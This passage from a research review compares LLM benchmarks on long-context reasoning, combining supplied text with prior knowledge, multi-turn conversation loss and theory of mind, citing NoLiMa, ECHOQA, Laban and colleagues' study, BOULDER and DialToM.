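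All three failures can produce the same wrong answer, so an accuracy score doesn't show which one occurred. NoLiMa and ECHOQA come closer to identifying the failure. NoLiMa keeps the question and the evidence the same and lengthens the surrounding text. ECHOQA first checks that a model can supply the missing fact by itself, then gives it a text to combine with that fact.

### One sentence in a long text

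In a "needle in a haystack" test, researchers hide a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and ask about it. The question usually repeats words from the sentence, so a model can find it by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this overlap. In one item, the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The surrounding text comes from books, and the test is repeated with the sentence at 26 different positions.

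The original experiments covered 12 models whose developers advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens of text, ten of them scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. The project's GitHub page, Adobe Research's *NoLiMa*, has results for newer models too. None of the models in this table reasoned in writing before answering:

| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
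|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 68.2% | 48.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1% | 49.0% | 24.5% | – |

The short-text scores show that these models usually know the linking fact and can use it. Adding more pages of a novel doesn't change whether a model knows where the Semper Opera House is, so missing knowledge can't explain GPT-4o's drop of nearly 30 points between short texts and 32,000 tokens. It might explain some of the 12% of short items that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong.

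### What happens when the words match

Modarressi and colleagues also asked direct questions that repeat the wording of the hidden sentence, such as which character lives next to the Semper Opera House. The model they tested answered these well even in long texts, so it could find a single sentence among thousands when the question used the same words.

In another control, NoLiMa kept the question about Dresden but listed several characters' names as possible answers, which also raised scores considerably. The options make guessing easier, but they also include the name "Yuki", which the model can match to the hidden sentence. The model still needs to know where the opera house is, so the improvement suggests that finding the sentence was a large part of the difficulty.

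Models scored lower when the question required a second fact. For example, a model asked who has been to the state of Saxony must also know that Dresden is in Saxony. Scores on these questions also fell faster as the text grew. Irrelevant sentences containing the question's key word lowered scores too. A passing mention of Dresden can distract the model from the sentence about Yuki.

### Why attention weakens

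Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention mechanism. A transformer scores each earlier word for relevance, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A word that also occurs in the question tends to score higher than one connected to the question only by a fact about the world. Every added page brings more words that can take weight away from the connected word.

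A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one relevant word scores *d* points higher than each of *n* irrelevant words, which all have the same score. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n}$$

If *d* is 10, as it might be for a matching word, the weight is 0.96 among 1,000 irrelevant words and 0.41 among 32,000. If *d* is 7, as it might be for a weaker association, the weight falls from 0.52 to 0.03. These numbers are invented, and a real model has many sets of attention weights, but the same increase in length reduces the weight of the weaker association by a much larger proportion.

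The order of the input adds to the problem because the question comes after the text, and most language models process each word using only the words before it. The model therefore processes the sentence about the opera house before it reaches the word "Dresden". Embedding search has a similar weakness on ImpliRet.

Modarressi and colleagues tested the effect of length separately from position by lengthening the text while keeping the hidden sentence at the same distance from the question. Scores on the two-step questions still fell. This supports their account, but only indirectly, because it relies on scores rather than measurements of attention.

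Changing how a model handles position can still help. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's encoding of word positions to suit the question. On NoLiMa, it raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The method supplies no facts about opera houses or food, so many of the model's original errors must have had a cause other than not knowing those facts. A newer but smaller Qwen3 model improved only from 4.0% to 8.3% at 32,000 tokens.

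### Reasoning in writing before answering

*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit reasoning, which a model writes out, from implicit reasoning, which happens only in its internal calculations. Explicit reasoning could help with NoLiMa by supplying the missing words. If a model writes that the Semper Opera House is a landmark in Dresden, it can then match "Semper Opera House" to the sentence about Yuki.

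Adobe Research tested this on NoLiMa-Hard, which consists of the ten pairs of questions and hidden sentences that earlier models found hardest:

| Model | Reasons in writing | Short texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 | No | 98.3% | 55.5% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | Yes | 97.1% | 73.0% | 31.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 87.5% | 47.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
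| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 89.5% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 99.9% | 90.7% | 61.1% | 38.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 99.9% | 92.0% | 60.1% | 31.1% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 99.6% | 57.4% | 20.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 99.1% | 73.9% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| o3 | Yes | 100.0% | 94.4% | 74.9% | 58.5% |

The first four rows show the effect of written reasoning most clearly, because each model appears with and without it. Llama 3.3 gained 17.5 points at 4,000 tokens but only 1.2 at 32,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most at 8,000 tokens, about ten points. Differences between models were often larger than these gains. OpenAI's o1 did worse than GPT-4o at 32,000 tokens despite reasoning in writing, while o3, released a few months later, scored nearly twice as high as o1.

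Written reasoning probably helps more with some links than with others. A model asked about brandade can write down that it contains fish and then look for someone who doesn't eat fish. If asked about Dresden, it would have to name the right landmark out of many or work out the location of every place the text mentions. The second approach takes much more writing as the text gets longer.

### Checking that the model knows the fact

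*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced ECHOQA, which tests how models combine a supplied text with what they learned in training. Cheng, Pan and colleagues first asked each model about a set of facts and kept only those it got right. They then paired each fact with a text they wrote or selected, and asked a multiple-choice question with "unknown" as an option. The facts came from four existing datasets and covered science, general knowledge and commonsense.

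The relationship between text and fact varied:

- **Complementary:** The text says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks about the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The model has to supply the fact that Earth is spherical.
- **Conflicting:** The text claims that fog is more likely to form in dry places, which contradicts what the model knows.
- **Irrelevant:** The text is on a similar subject but has no bearing on the answer.

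In one complementary item, the text says that an invented bat species roosts with *Myotis nattereri*, a real bat, and the question is what the roosting partner preys on. Without the text, Llama 3.1 reasoned that bats eat insects and correctly picked a family of moths. With the text, it identified the partner but answered "unknown", because the text did not mention that bat's prey.

Many models responded this way. The table shows how often they chose "unknown" on the complementary science questions, although an answer was available:

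| Model | Question only | With the text | With the text, told to use own knowledge | With the text and the missing fact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-preview | 65.8% | 46.1% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 59.9% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1% | 76.1% | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 23.9% | 62.7% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion parameters | 40.3% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 28.6% |

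Even the prompt for the second column told models to combine the text with their own knowledge. The prompt for the third column stressed that the text was not sufficient.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that every model did not use its own knowledge in more than 60% of cases involving scientific facts. They read 200 of Llama 3.1's failures on questions it had answered correctly without the text. In 93.5% of them, it relied on the text and the options, and even responded that it had too little information.

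The comparison with the first column needs care because nobody can know where an invented bat roosts without the text, so "unknown" is the most defensible answer to the question alone. Llama 3.1 often got such questions right without the text by eliminating implausible options. When given the text, it stopped guessing and also failed to recall what it knew.

The last column is more informative because it shows the effect of adding only the missing fact to the text, a control that the DREAM experiments lacked. Adding the fact cut GPT-4o's "unknown" answers from 59.9% to 8.1% and nearly eliminated Llama 3.1's, so both models could usually join the two facts once both were in the text.

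This control can't establish whether the model already knew the missing fact, because supplying it would also help a model that didn't. The initial check is too weak to establish this either. It could be a single question, such as whether cats prey on fish, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". A model that guessed between yes and no would pass half the time, so models may never have known some of the facts they seemed to ignore.

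The questions with irrelevant texts are better evidence that models had the knowledge. On one set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 50.4% of the time when told simply to combine the text with its knowledge, but only 0.5% of the time when told to write out what it knew first. For Llama 3.1, the figure fell from 55.1% to 2.3%. The second instruction contained no facts, and accuracy rose as "unknown" answers fell.

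All the models in Cheng and colleagues' tests reasoned in writing, so written reasoning alone did not prevent the problem. In the bat answer, for example, Llama 3.1 used its reasoning to search the text for something that wasn't there, when it needed to recall what bats eat. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to answer either from a supplied text or from memory, but rarely from both at once.

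When the text contradicted their own knowledge, few models other than o1-preview kept to that knowledge in more than 10% of cases. Following the text is sometimes right, because answers in a reading test should rest on the text, and a newer document may correct an outdated fact. Commonsense knowledge was harder to override. When told to state their own knowledge first and trust it, most models kept to it in over 60% of the commonsense cases.

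The models tested on ECHOQA all date from 2024, and there appear to be no published results for newer ones. The only reasoning model among them, o1-preview, answered "unknown" to just 6.1% of the questions with irrelevant texts, even without a special instruction. Current reasoning models would probably do better on the complementary questions too than GPT-4o did in 2024.

### Writing the linking fact into a long text

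Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, combined features of both designs. They took NoLiMa's items about a vegan and a lactose-intolerant person and added a second sentence with the linking fact, for example that brandade is a fish dish. Models had to answer and cite the lines that supported their answer. The texts ranged from 10,000 to a million characters, or up to roughly 240,000 tokens. These are the shares of cases in which models cited each sentence:

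| Model | Remark about the person | Linking fact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

The result for o3-mini fits NoLiMa's account well. The model usually found the sentence about the dish, which shares the word "brandade" with the question. The remark that Stuart is vegan shares no such word, and the model missed it nearly half the time, even with the linking fact supplied.

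Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have scored low for citing the linking fact because a model that already knows what brandade contains doesn't need the sentence. Its 64.6% for citing the remark about the person is more worrying, because the model could learn that Stuart is vegan only from the text.

Even in this version, the text doesn't state that vegans don't eat fish. Banerjee and colleagues also tested questions for which the text left out no needed fact. In one, the text says that a company launched a wearable called FitBand and, elsewhere, that the same company is based in Mumbai. The question asks which wearable came from a company in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length, and Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% in texts of up to 700,000 characters. Joining two distant facts was therefore not a problem in itself. However, the surrounding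 text consisted of unrelated one-sentence facts, which may be easier to ignore than passages from books.

In a further variation, the added sentence was false, for example that falafel contains minced lamb. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also still answered well. GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models declined more sharply. The models tested in ECHOQA followed false texts far more readily, but the false statement in ECHOQA usually answered the question directly. In this variation, a model has to accept the false statement and then use it to draw a conclusion about someone else.

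Asking for citations could also improve the answers. On the NoLiMa items, it raised the accuracy of the Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but did not help GPT-OSS-120B. Having to cite a line may make a model search the text more thoroughly for evidence.

Banerjee and colleagues used only four wordings of the remark about the person, always placed it in the middle of the text, and put the linking fact at only four positions, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other subjects. No leading model from late 2026 appears to have a published score on the original NoLiMa questions. Current leading models would very likely score well above those tested in early 2025, given how reliably GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash found the remark.

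### Missing, not recalled or not combined

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often models lack a fact and how often they store it but fail to recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the text that preceded it in the original article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without written reasoning, could not reliably recall 25% to 33%.

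To pass the recall test, a model had to answer four questions about each fact correctly, two of them in the reverse direction. It might answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The 25% to 33% is therefore not the expected error rate on a single question. Models could often recognise the answers to reverse questions among several options, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

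NoLiMa's questions can require the same kind of reversal. A model may easily recall Dresden when it reads about the Semper Opera House, but not think of the opera house when it reads about Dresden. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, writing out their reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

There is less evidence that large models recall a fact and then fail to combine it with the text. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found this kind of weakness in a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. After separate training in recalling facts and in reading new ones, the model did poorly on questions that required both, but it reached 90.3% on familiar types of combined question after training on them directly. Larger models have had far more varied training, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 usually answered correctly in ECHOQA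 when both facts were in the text. A model that writes a recalled fact into its reasoning is in much the same position, because it then has both facts in writing.

For everyday and widely known facts, the results therefore mostly point to a failure to recall the fact when it is needed. A reminder to use prior knowledge can be enough to prevent this in a short text. In a long text, the model also has to find the relevant sentence, which is harder when the fact linking it to the question is left out.

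Missing knowledge may still matter more for specialised questions, such as those about a rare disease or an unusual machine. None of these tests measures how often models lack the facts needed to answer such questions. ECHOQA tried to exclude facts that models didn't know, NoLiMa chose facts that most models knew, and Calderon and colleagues took theirs from an encyclopedia that developers almost certainly include in training data.

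## The same problem in one message and spread over a conversation

Comparing different benchmarks cannot show whether spreading a problem over a conversation makes it harder, because the problems differ too. MultiChallenge's scores did not fall as conversations got longer, and Ghaddar and colleagues attributed CHARPEVAL's low scores to evidence scattered across the input, but neither benchmark also gave models the same information in a single message. A better test gives models the same problem both in one message and over a conversation, changing nothing else.

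### Cutting a problem into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues cut problems from existing benchmarks into short pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready. The user then adds, one message at a time, the sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting gets three hours and then has to change its answer.

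Each model received every problem in three forms: the original message, a single message listing all the pieces, and a conversation with the pieces spread over it. The list is a control, because if a model does well on it and badly in the conversation, the rewording can't have caused the drop.

GPT-4o mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece at a time and chose which, so it could answer a question with the relevant piece. The tested model received no warning that the information would arrive in stages. It could attempt an answer at every turn, and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt. This gives the conversational form an advantage, since the other two forms allow only one attempt.

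The experiment covered 600 problems of six kinds and 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ten runs of each problem in each form, it produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are the scores averaged over the models:

| Task | Original message | List in one message | Conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python function | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database query | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
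| Commands to other software | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School arithmetic | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Caption for a table | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summary of about 20 documents | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The first four rows show percentages of correct answers, and the last two show marks for quality out of 100. Scores were lower in conversation than in the original form for all but one of the 88 combinations of model and task. Models lost an average of 39% of their original score, so a model that scored 90 would typically fall to about 55. Strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its score, and the smallest Llama model kept 62.5%.

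When models got the pieces of a problem as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score. Laban and colleagues had discarded problems on which models scored much worse with the list than with the original in a preliminary test, which partly explains the high figure. But this selection can't explain why models scored lower in the conversation than with the list, because both use the same pieces.

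Spreading a task over several messages does not always lower scores. In another test, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation into English. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. A model can translate each pair of sentences separately, but one new condition can change an entire database query. The loss therefore seems to arise when a model has to combine new information with what it already has and revise its answer.

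### Best runs and worst runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. Laban and colleagues used this variation to divide the loss into two parts. For the scores *S* from repeated runs of one problem, they define

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Here P₉₀ is the 90th percentile, a score that only about a tenth of runs exceed, and P₁₀ is the 10th. Aptitude measures how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Researchers calculate both for each problem and then average each one across problems.

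Suppose a model attempts ten problems ten times each. Its average score drops from 90 in the one-message form to 60 in conversation, and there are several ways this could happen:

| Form | Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One message | Nine problems always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Conversation | Six problems always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
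| Conversation | Nine problems right in six or seven runs each, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Conversation | Three problems always right, five right in six runs each, two always wrong | 60 | 80 | 50 |

In the second row, the model can no longer solve three of the problems. In the third, it can still solve all nine, but not dependably. Laban and colleagues consider the last row closest to their results, though they give its unreliability as 60, not 50. In the real experiment, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, and the best and worst runs of the same problem were about 50 points apart.

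The paper concludes that most of the loss is in reliability. However, its definitions make this result likely on tasks graded pass or fail. If a model solves a problem in ten out of ten single messages but only two out of ten conversations, its aptitude is 100 in both cases, and the entire loss counts as unreliability. The small drop in aptitude shows only that models could still succeed occasionally.

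Making the models less random did not help much. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it received the original message and about 30 in conversation. A slightly different reply in the first turn can change the rest of the conversation.

Two messages were enough to make GPT-4o less reliable. Laban and colleagues cut 31 problems into anywhere from one to eight pieces, and the model's unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two. These problems were more complex than most in the experiment, so splitting a simpler request over two messages might do less harm.

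### Answering before the facts are in

In one conversation, the user asks the smallest Llama model for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, and then reveals that he made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one. A normal roll has 600 and a normal muffin 450, so the total is

$$200 \times \frac{600}{3} + 300 \times \frac{450}{3} = 40{,}000 + 45{,}000 = 85{,}000$$

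In its first reply, before it had any of this information, the model made up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and estimated their calories. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls, the model added them to the list as a fifth type. It later correctly calculated 40,000 for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but it gave 45,000 as its final answer instead of the total originally requested.

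Laban and colleagues found similar behaviour throughout the experiment. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64.4 when their first attempt came in the last fifth. Later attempts also grew longer, as if models were adding to old answers instead of replacing them. Even correct programs were 27% longer in conversation than in response to the original message.

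Models tended to lose information from the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to the newest documents and 13% were to those from the first turn, but only 8% were to those from the second turn and 8% to those from the third.

The link between early answers and low scores does not prove that one caused the other, because some problems may both lead models to guess early and be harder to solve. Stronger evidence comes from a test of whether repeating the information helps.

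### Restating the request

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding models what the user had said. In one, each new message also repeated everything from the earlier ones. In the other, the conversation went ahead as usual, and if the model had still not found the answer at the end, a final message told it so and listed all the pieces again. These are average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

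| Form | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Conversation with everything repeated at each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Conversation with one full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The list at the end recovered about half of what the models had lost. It is less practical than repeating everything at each turn, because nobody knows which message of a real conversation will be the last.

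The final message gave GPT-4o all the pieces at once and another attempt, but it still scored 14 points lower than when a conversation began with the same list. If the earlier turns had done no harm, it should have scored at least as high. Something in those turns, most likely the model's own wrong answers, continued to mislead it.

This supports the researchers' advice that users ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. Warning the model does little. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its programming score rose by about seven points, but its score for writing commands to other software fell by six.

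Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation, arguing that the models are capable enough but misjudge what users want. According to *SeDT* (2026), their method reconstructs a single complete instruction from the conversation, then carries it out in a separate step. They report that this significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the results on the list already show that models can usually solve the problem when they have all the pieces at once.

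Training can also remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used two copies of the same model. One copy received the whole problem in one message, and the other was trained to match its behaviour when given the problem over a conversation. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their one-message performance.

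### Newer models

Laban's team has repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than this suggests, because The Decoder says the test compared the conversation with the list, and the original loss measured that way was about 36%. The article gives no scores for individual models, and there appear to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026.

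Other evidence suggests that newer models still answer too early. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with missing facts. The models had to ask for each fact, whereas Laban's simulated user supplies the facts over time even if the model never asks. They usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped asking too soon. On logic problems, they answered correctly when given all the missing facts, so the failures came from not asking for enough.

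But the same researchers had to make their arithmetic problems harder, because current models could already solve ordinary school problems reliably by asking for the missing numbers. Such a model would probably have little trouble with the problem about Jay's snowballs if it asked before answering.

### How realistic the simulated user is

The instructions to GPT-4o mini describe a user who is "inherently lazy" and should volunteer as little information as possible. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) later tested conversations in which a system retrieves documents. It uses nearly the same wording, so any weakness in the design of this imaginary user could affect its results too.

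Laban and colleagues checked 200 conversations by hand and found that mistakes by the simulator had invalidated only about 2%. This shows that the simulator followed its instructions, but not that people behave this way. The researchers acknowledge that revealing one small piece at a time is unrealistic and may be an unfair test of the models, but they cite an experiment in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time. People therefore commonly leave things out, even if they don't normally reveal information in such small steps.

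They believe that their results probably understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies everything needed in the end and never changes its mind. That is plausible, but the simulated user is also unusually unhelpful. It may not ask questions, and in the pastry conversation it never pointed out that Andrew had not made any croissants. Many people would have objected at once, and the model might then have recovered. It is therefore unknown whether real conversations cause more or less loss than 39%. People can also hold on to a first guess, but nobody tested them on these problems to measure how often they would.

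### A reasoning problem at the end of a chat

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) avoids the need for a simulated user by scripting every turn before the final reply, including the assistant's. The tested model writes only that reply, so it can't be misled by its own earlier mistakes, and it has all the information it needs before it answers.

Their benchmark, BOULDER, has 800 questions of eight kinds about trains, hotels, restaurants and sights around Cambridge. In the isolated form, the model receives the question and the relevant data. In the dialogue form, it plays a travel assistant, and the same data appears as the results of searches it supposedly made. It also receives instructions for the role and descriptions of search and booking tools, none of which can answer the question.

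In one item, sunset is at 19:57 and the user wants the last train that arrives before then. A model correctly chose the 17:59 departure when it got the whole problem in one message. When the problem was spread over a conversation, the model recommended the 19:59, which leaves after sunset.

On the isolated questions, all but one of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just over 0.70 because it often tried to write Python code instead of solving the problem. For questions about distances and the time between trains, the score depends on the size of the error, so the averages are not the share of correct answers. Scores were substantially lower in the dialogue. The drop was generally larger for small models such as Qwen3 4B, but was also statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

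The published examples of replies in the dialogue include at least one error for each kind of question:

| Question | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel price | Command A | Gave a total of £1,024, then listed costs that add up to £1,188 |
| Ticket price | DeepSeek V3.2 | Charged 60% of the fare after a 60% discount |
| Last train before sunset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chose a train although a later one also arrived in time |
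| Time between trains | Qwen3 30B | Answered 30 minutes instead of 60 and invented trains to match |
| Opening hours | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rejected a restaurant that was open for the whole period |
| Distance | Mistral Small | Answered 1.5 miles when the distance was about 600 metres |
| Direction | Mistral Small | Answered "yes" almost every time |
| Shortest walk | DeepSeek V3.2 | Asked which hotel the user was staying at, which it already knew |

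Models seem to have given several of these answers before working anything out. Command A, for example, stated its total and then tried to justify it. On the isolated questions, by contrast, models usually wrote out long chains of reasoning.

### Which parts of the dialogue do the damage

The dialogue form differs from the isolated one in several ways at once, so Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

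| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Add earlier turns to the isolated question | Lower |
| Merge the user's messages in the dialogue into one | Higher |
| Add only the assistant's role to the isolated question | Lower for at least half of the models |
| Remove the tools from the dialogue | Often higher, but still below the isolated form |
| Remove unrelated topics and their tools from the dialogue | Mixed |
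| Tell the model in the dialogue to take more time for reasoning | Higher for some models, but still well below the isolated form |

The first two changes are the best evidence that the conversational form itself matters. Adding turns to a problem made it harder, and removing them made it easier. Kartáč and colleagues consider the conversational form the most important of the causes they tested.

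The role had an effect even though it was only two instructions: to act as a helpful travel guide for Cambridge and to stay friendly and polite. These instructions can make replies much shorter, which leaves less room for working out the answer. In a separate test, limiting the assistant to two sentences often lowered scores only slightly further, because replies in the dialogue were already short. Asking the assistant to take more time did not make its replies longer, which may be why it helped so little.

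Models that reason at length before replying might avoid much of this loss, since they can do so even when the reply is short. Kartáč and colleagues consider such models an obvious solution, but too slow and expensive for this kind of assistant. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. The two results are compatible, because reasoning can help a travel assistant add up a bill when it has every price, but a model can't use reasoning to find out that Jay's snowballs will melt before the user has said so.

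### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

In DREAM and LoCoMo, the model reads a finished conversation between other people. It sees every turn before it answers, and it has made no early guess that it might stick to. The closest form that Laban and colleagues tested is the list in one message, and models did nearly as well on the list as on the original problem. The 39% loss therefore cannot explain low scores on DREAM and LoCoMo.

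A list of pieces is still easier to read than a real transcript, because almost every line matters, there are no speakers to tell apart, and no remark overrides an earlier one. The good results on the list therefore don't show that models read transcripts equally well.

The questions in ConvFinQA come in stages, but each has its own answer, just as each pair of German sentences has its own translation. The stages therefore divide the work without making the model guess at missing figures.

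The results apply more directly to MultiChallenge, where the model has to write the next reply in a chat. As in BOULDER, other models or people wrote the earlier turns, so part of MultiChallenge's difficulty may come from the assistant's role and the form of the conversation. Putting the girlfriend's nut allergy and the request for desserts into a single message would test this. If a model that suggested desserts with nuts in the conversation left out the nuts here, it would have the necessary knowledge and the ability to apply it, and the conversation would have caused the failure.

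An equivalent test for the reading benchmarks would be to rewrite a dialogue as a paragraph and ask the same question about both. For DREAM's birthday question, the paragraph would report both speakers' remarks in the third person. Neither Laban and colleagues nor Kartáč and colleagues made this comparison, so their experiments don't show how much harder it is to read a conversation than the same facts in prose.

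## Models compared with lay people and professionals (DialToM and DiagnosticIQ)

On ConvFinQA, the best model of 2022 trailed finance experts but beat crowd workers. The choice of human comparison group matters even more in two benchmarks from 2026, DialToM and DiagnosticIQ. In DialToM, crowd workers scored about the same as guessing, and the two experts answered only 20 questions. DiagnosticIQ compares models with nine people who work with machinery but have no certificate in diagnosing its faults.

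### Inferring a state of mind and predicting what comes next

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. *DialToM* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests it with excerpts of about 200 words from real dialogues. In some, a counsellor talks with a client about a habit such as drinking. In others, a helper supports someone in distress, or one person tries to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. GPT-4o then described the state of mind of the client, help-seeker or potential donor under six headings: belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust in the other speaker. It also wrote three wrong descriptions for each heading.

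In the first task, the reader gets the dialogue and chooses the right description from four. In one item, a potential donor suggests giving half of the $2 on offer and agrees when the persuader proposes a dollar each. The correct description of the donor's intention is "I will donate $1 to Save The Children." The wrong options are to give the full $2, to decide later and to keep all the money.

In the second task, the reader doesn't get the dialogue. Instead, the reader gets all six correct descriptions and chooses between four short continuations. One is what the speakers really said next, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. Yadav and colleagues withheld the dialogue so that models could not pick a continuation just because it matched the topic or wording. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of dialogue:

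| Who answered | State of mind, from the dialogue | Continuation, from the state of mind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 15.9% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 68.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.7% | 11.2% |
| Crowd workers | 26.9% | – |

Of the 14 models tested, 11 averaged over 80% on the first task. On the second, only the two Gemini Pro models averaged above the 25% expected from guessing. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can identify a state of mind but can't use it to predict what happens next.

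The difference between the two scores can mislead if it is reported without the scores themselves. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines a similar gap and points out that it can be small because a model does badly on both tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are 15 points apart and the small Llama model's are 19 points apart, but only Gemini did well.

### Why the crowd workers scored so low

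The crowd workers scored between 24% and 32% on the first task, depending on the kind of dialogue. Nearly every model scores higher than people if these workers are the human baseline. On the persuasion dialogues, the chance-corrected gap is meaningless because the human score of 24% is below the guessing rate.

Yadav and colleagues suggest fatigue and information overload as causes. Three workers each answered 900 questions, and the researchers estimate that each question takes at least two minutes of concentration. Few people would stay attentive for the 30 hours this requires. But if the workers had been tired and clicking at random, their mistakes would have overlapped less. The published counts imply that all three missed the same question 583 times, compared with about 380 times for three people guessing. When all three were wrong, they nearly always chose the same option, which guessers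 would do only one time in nine.

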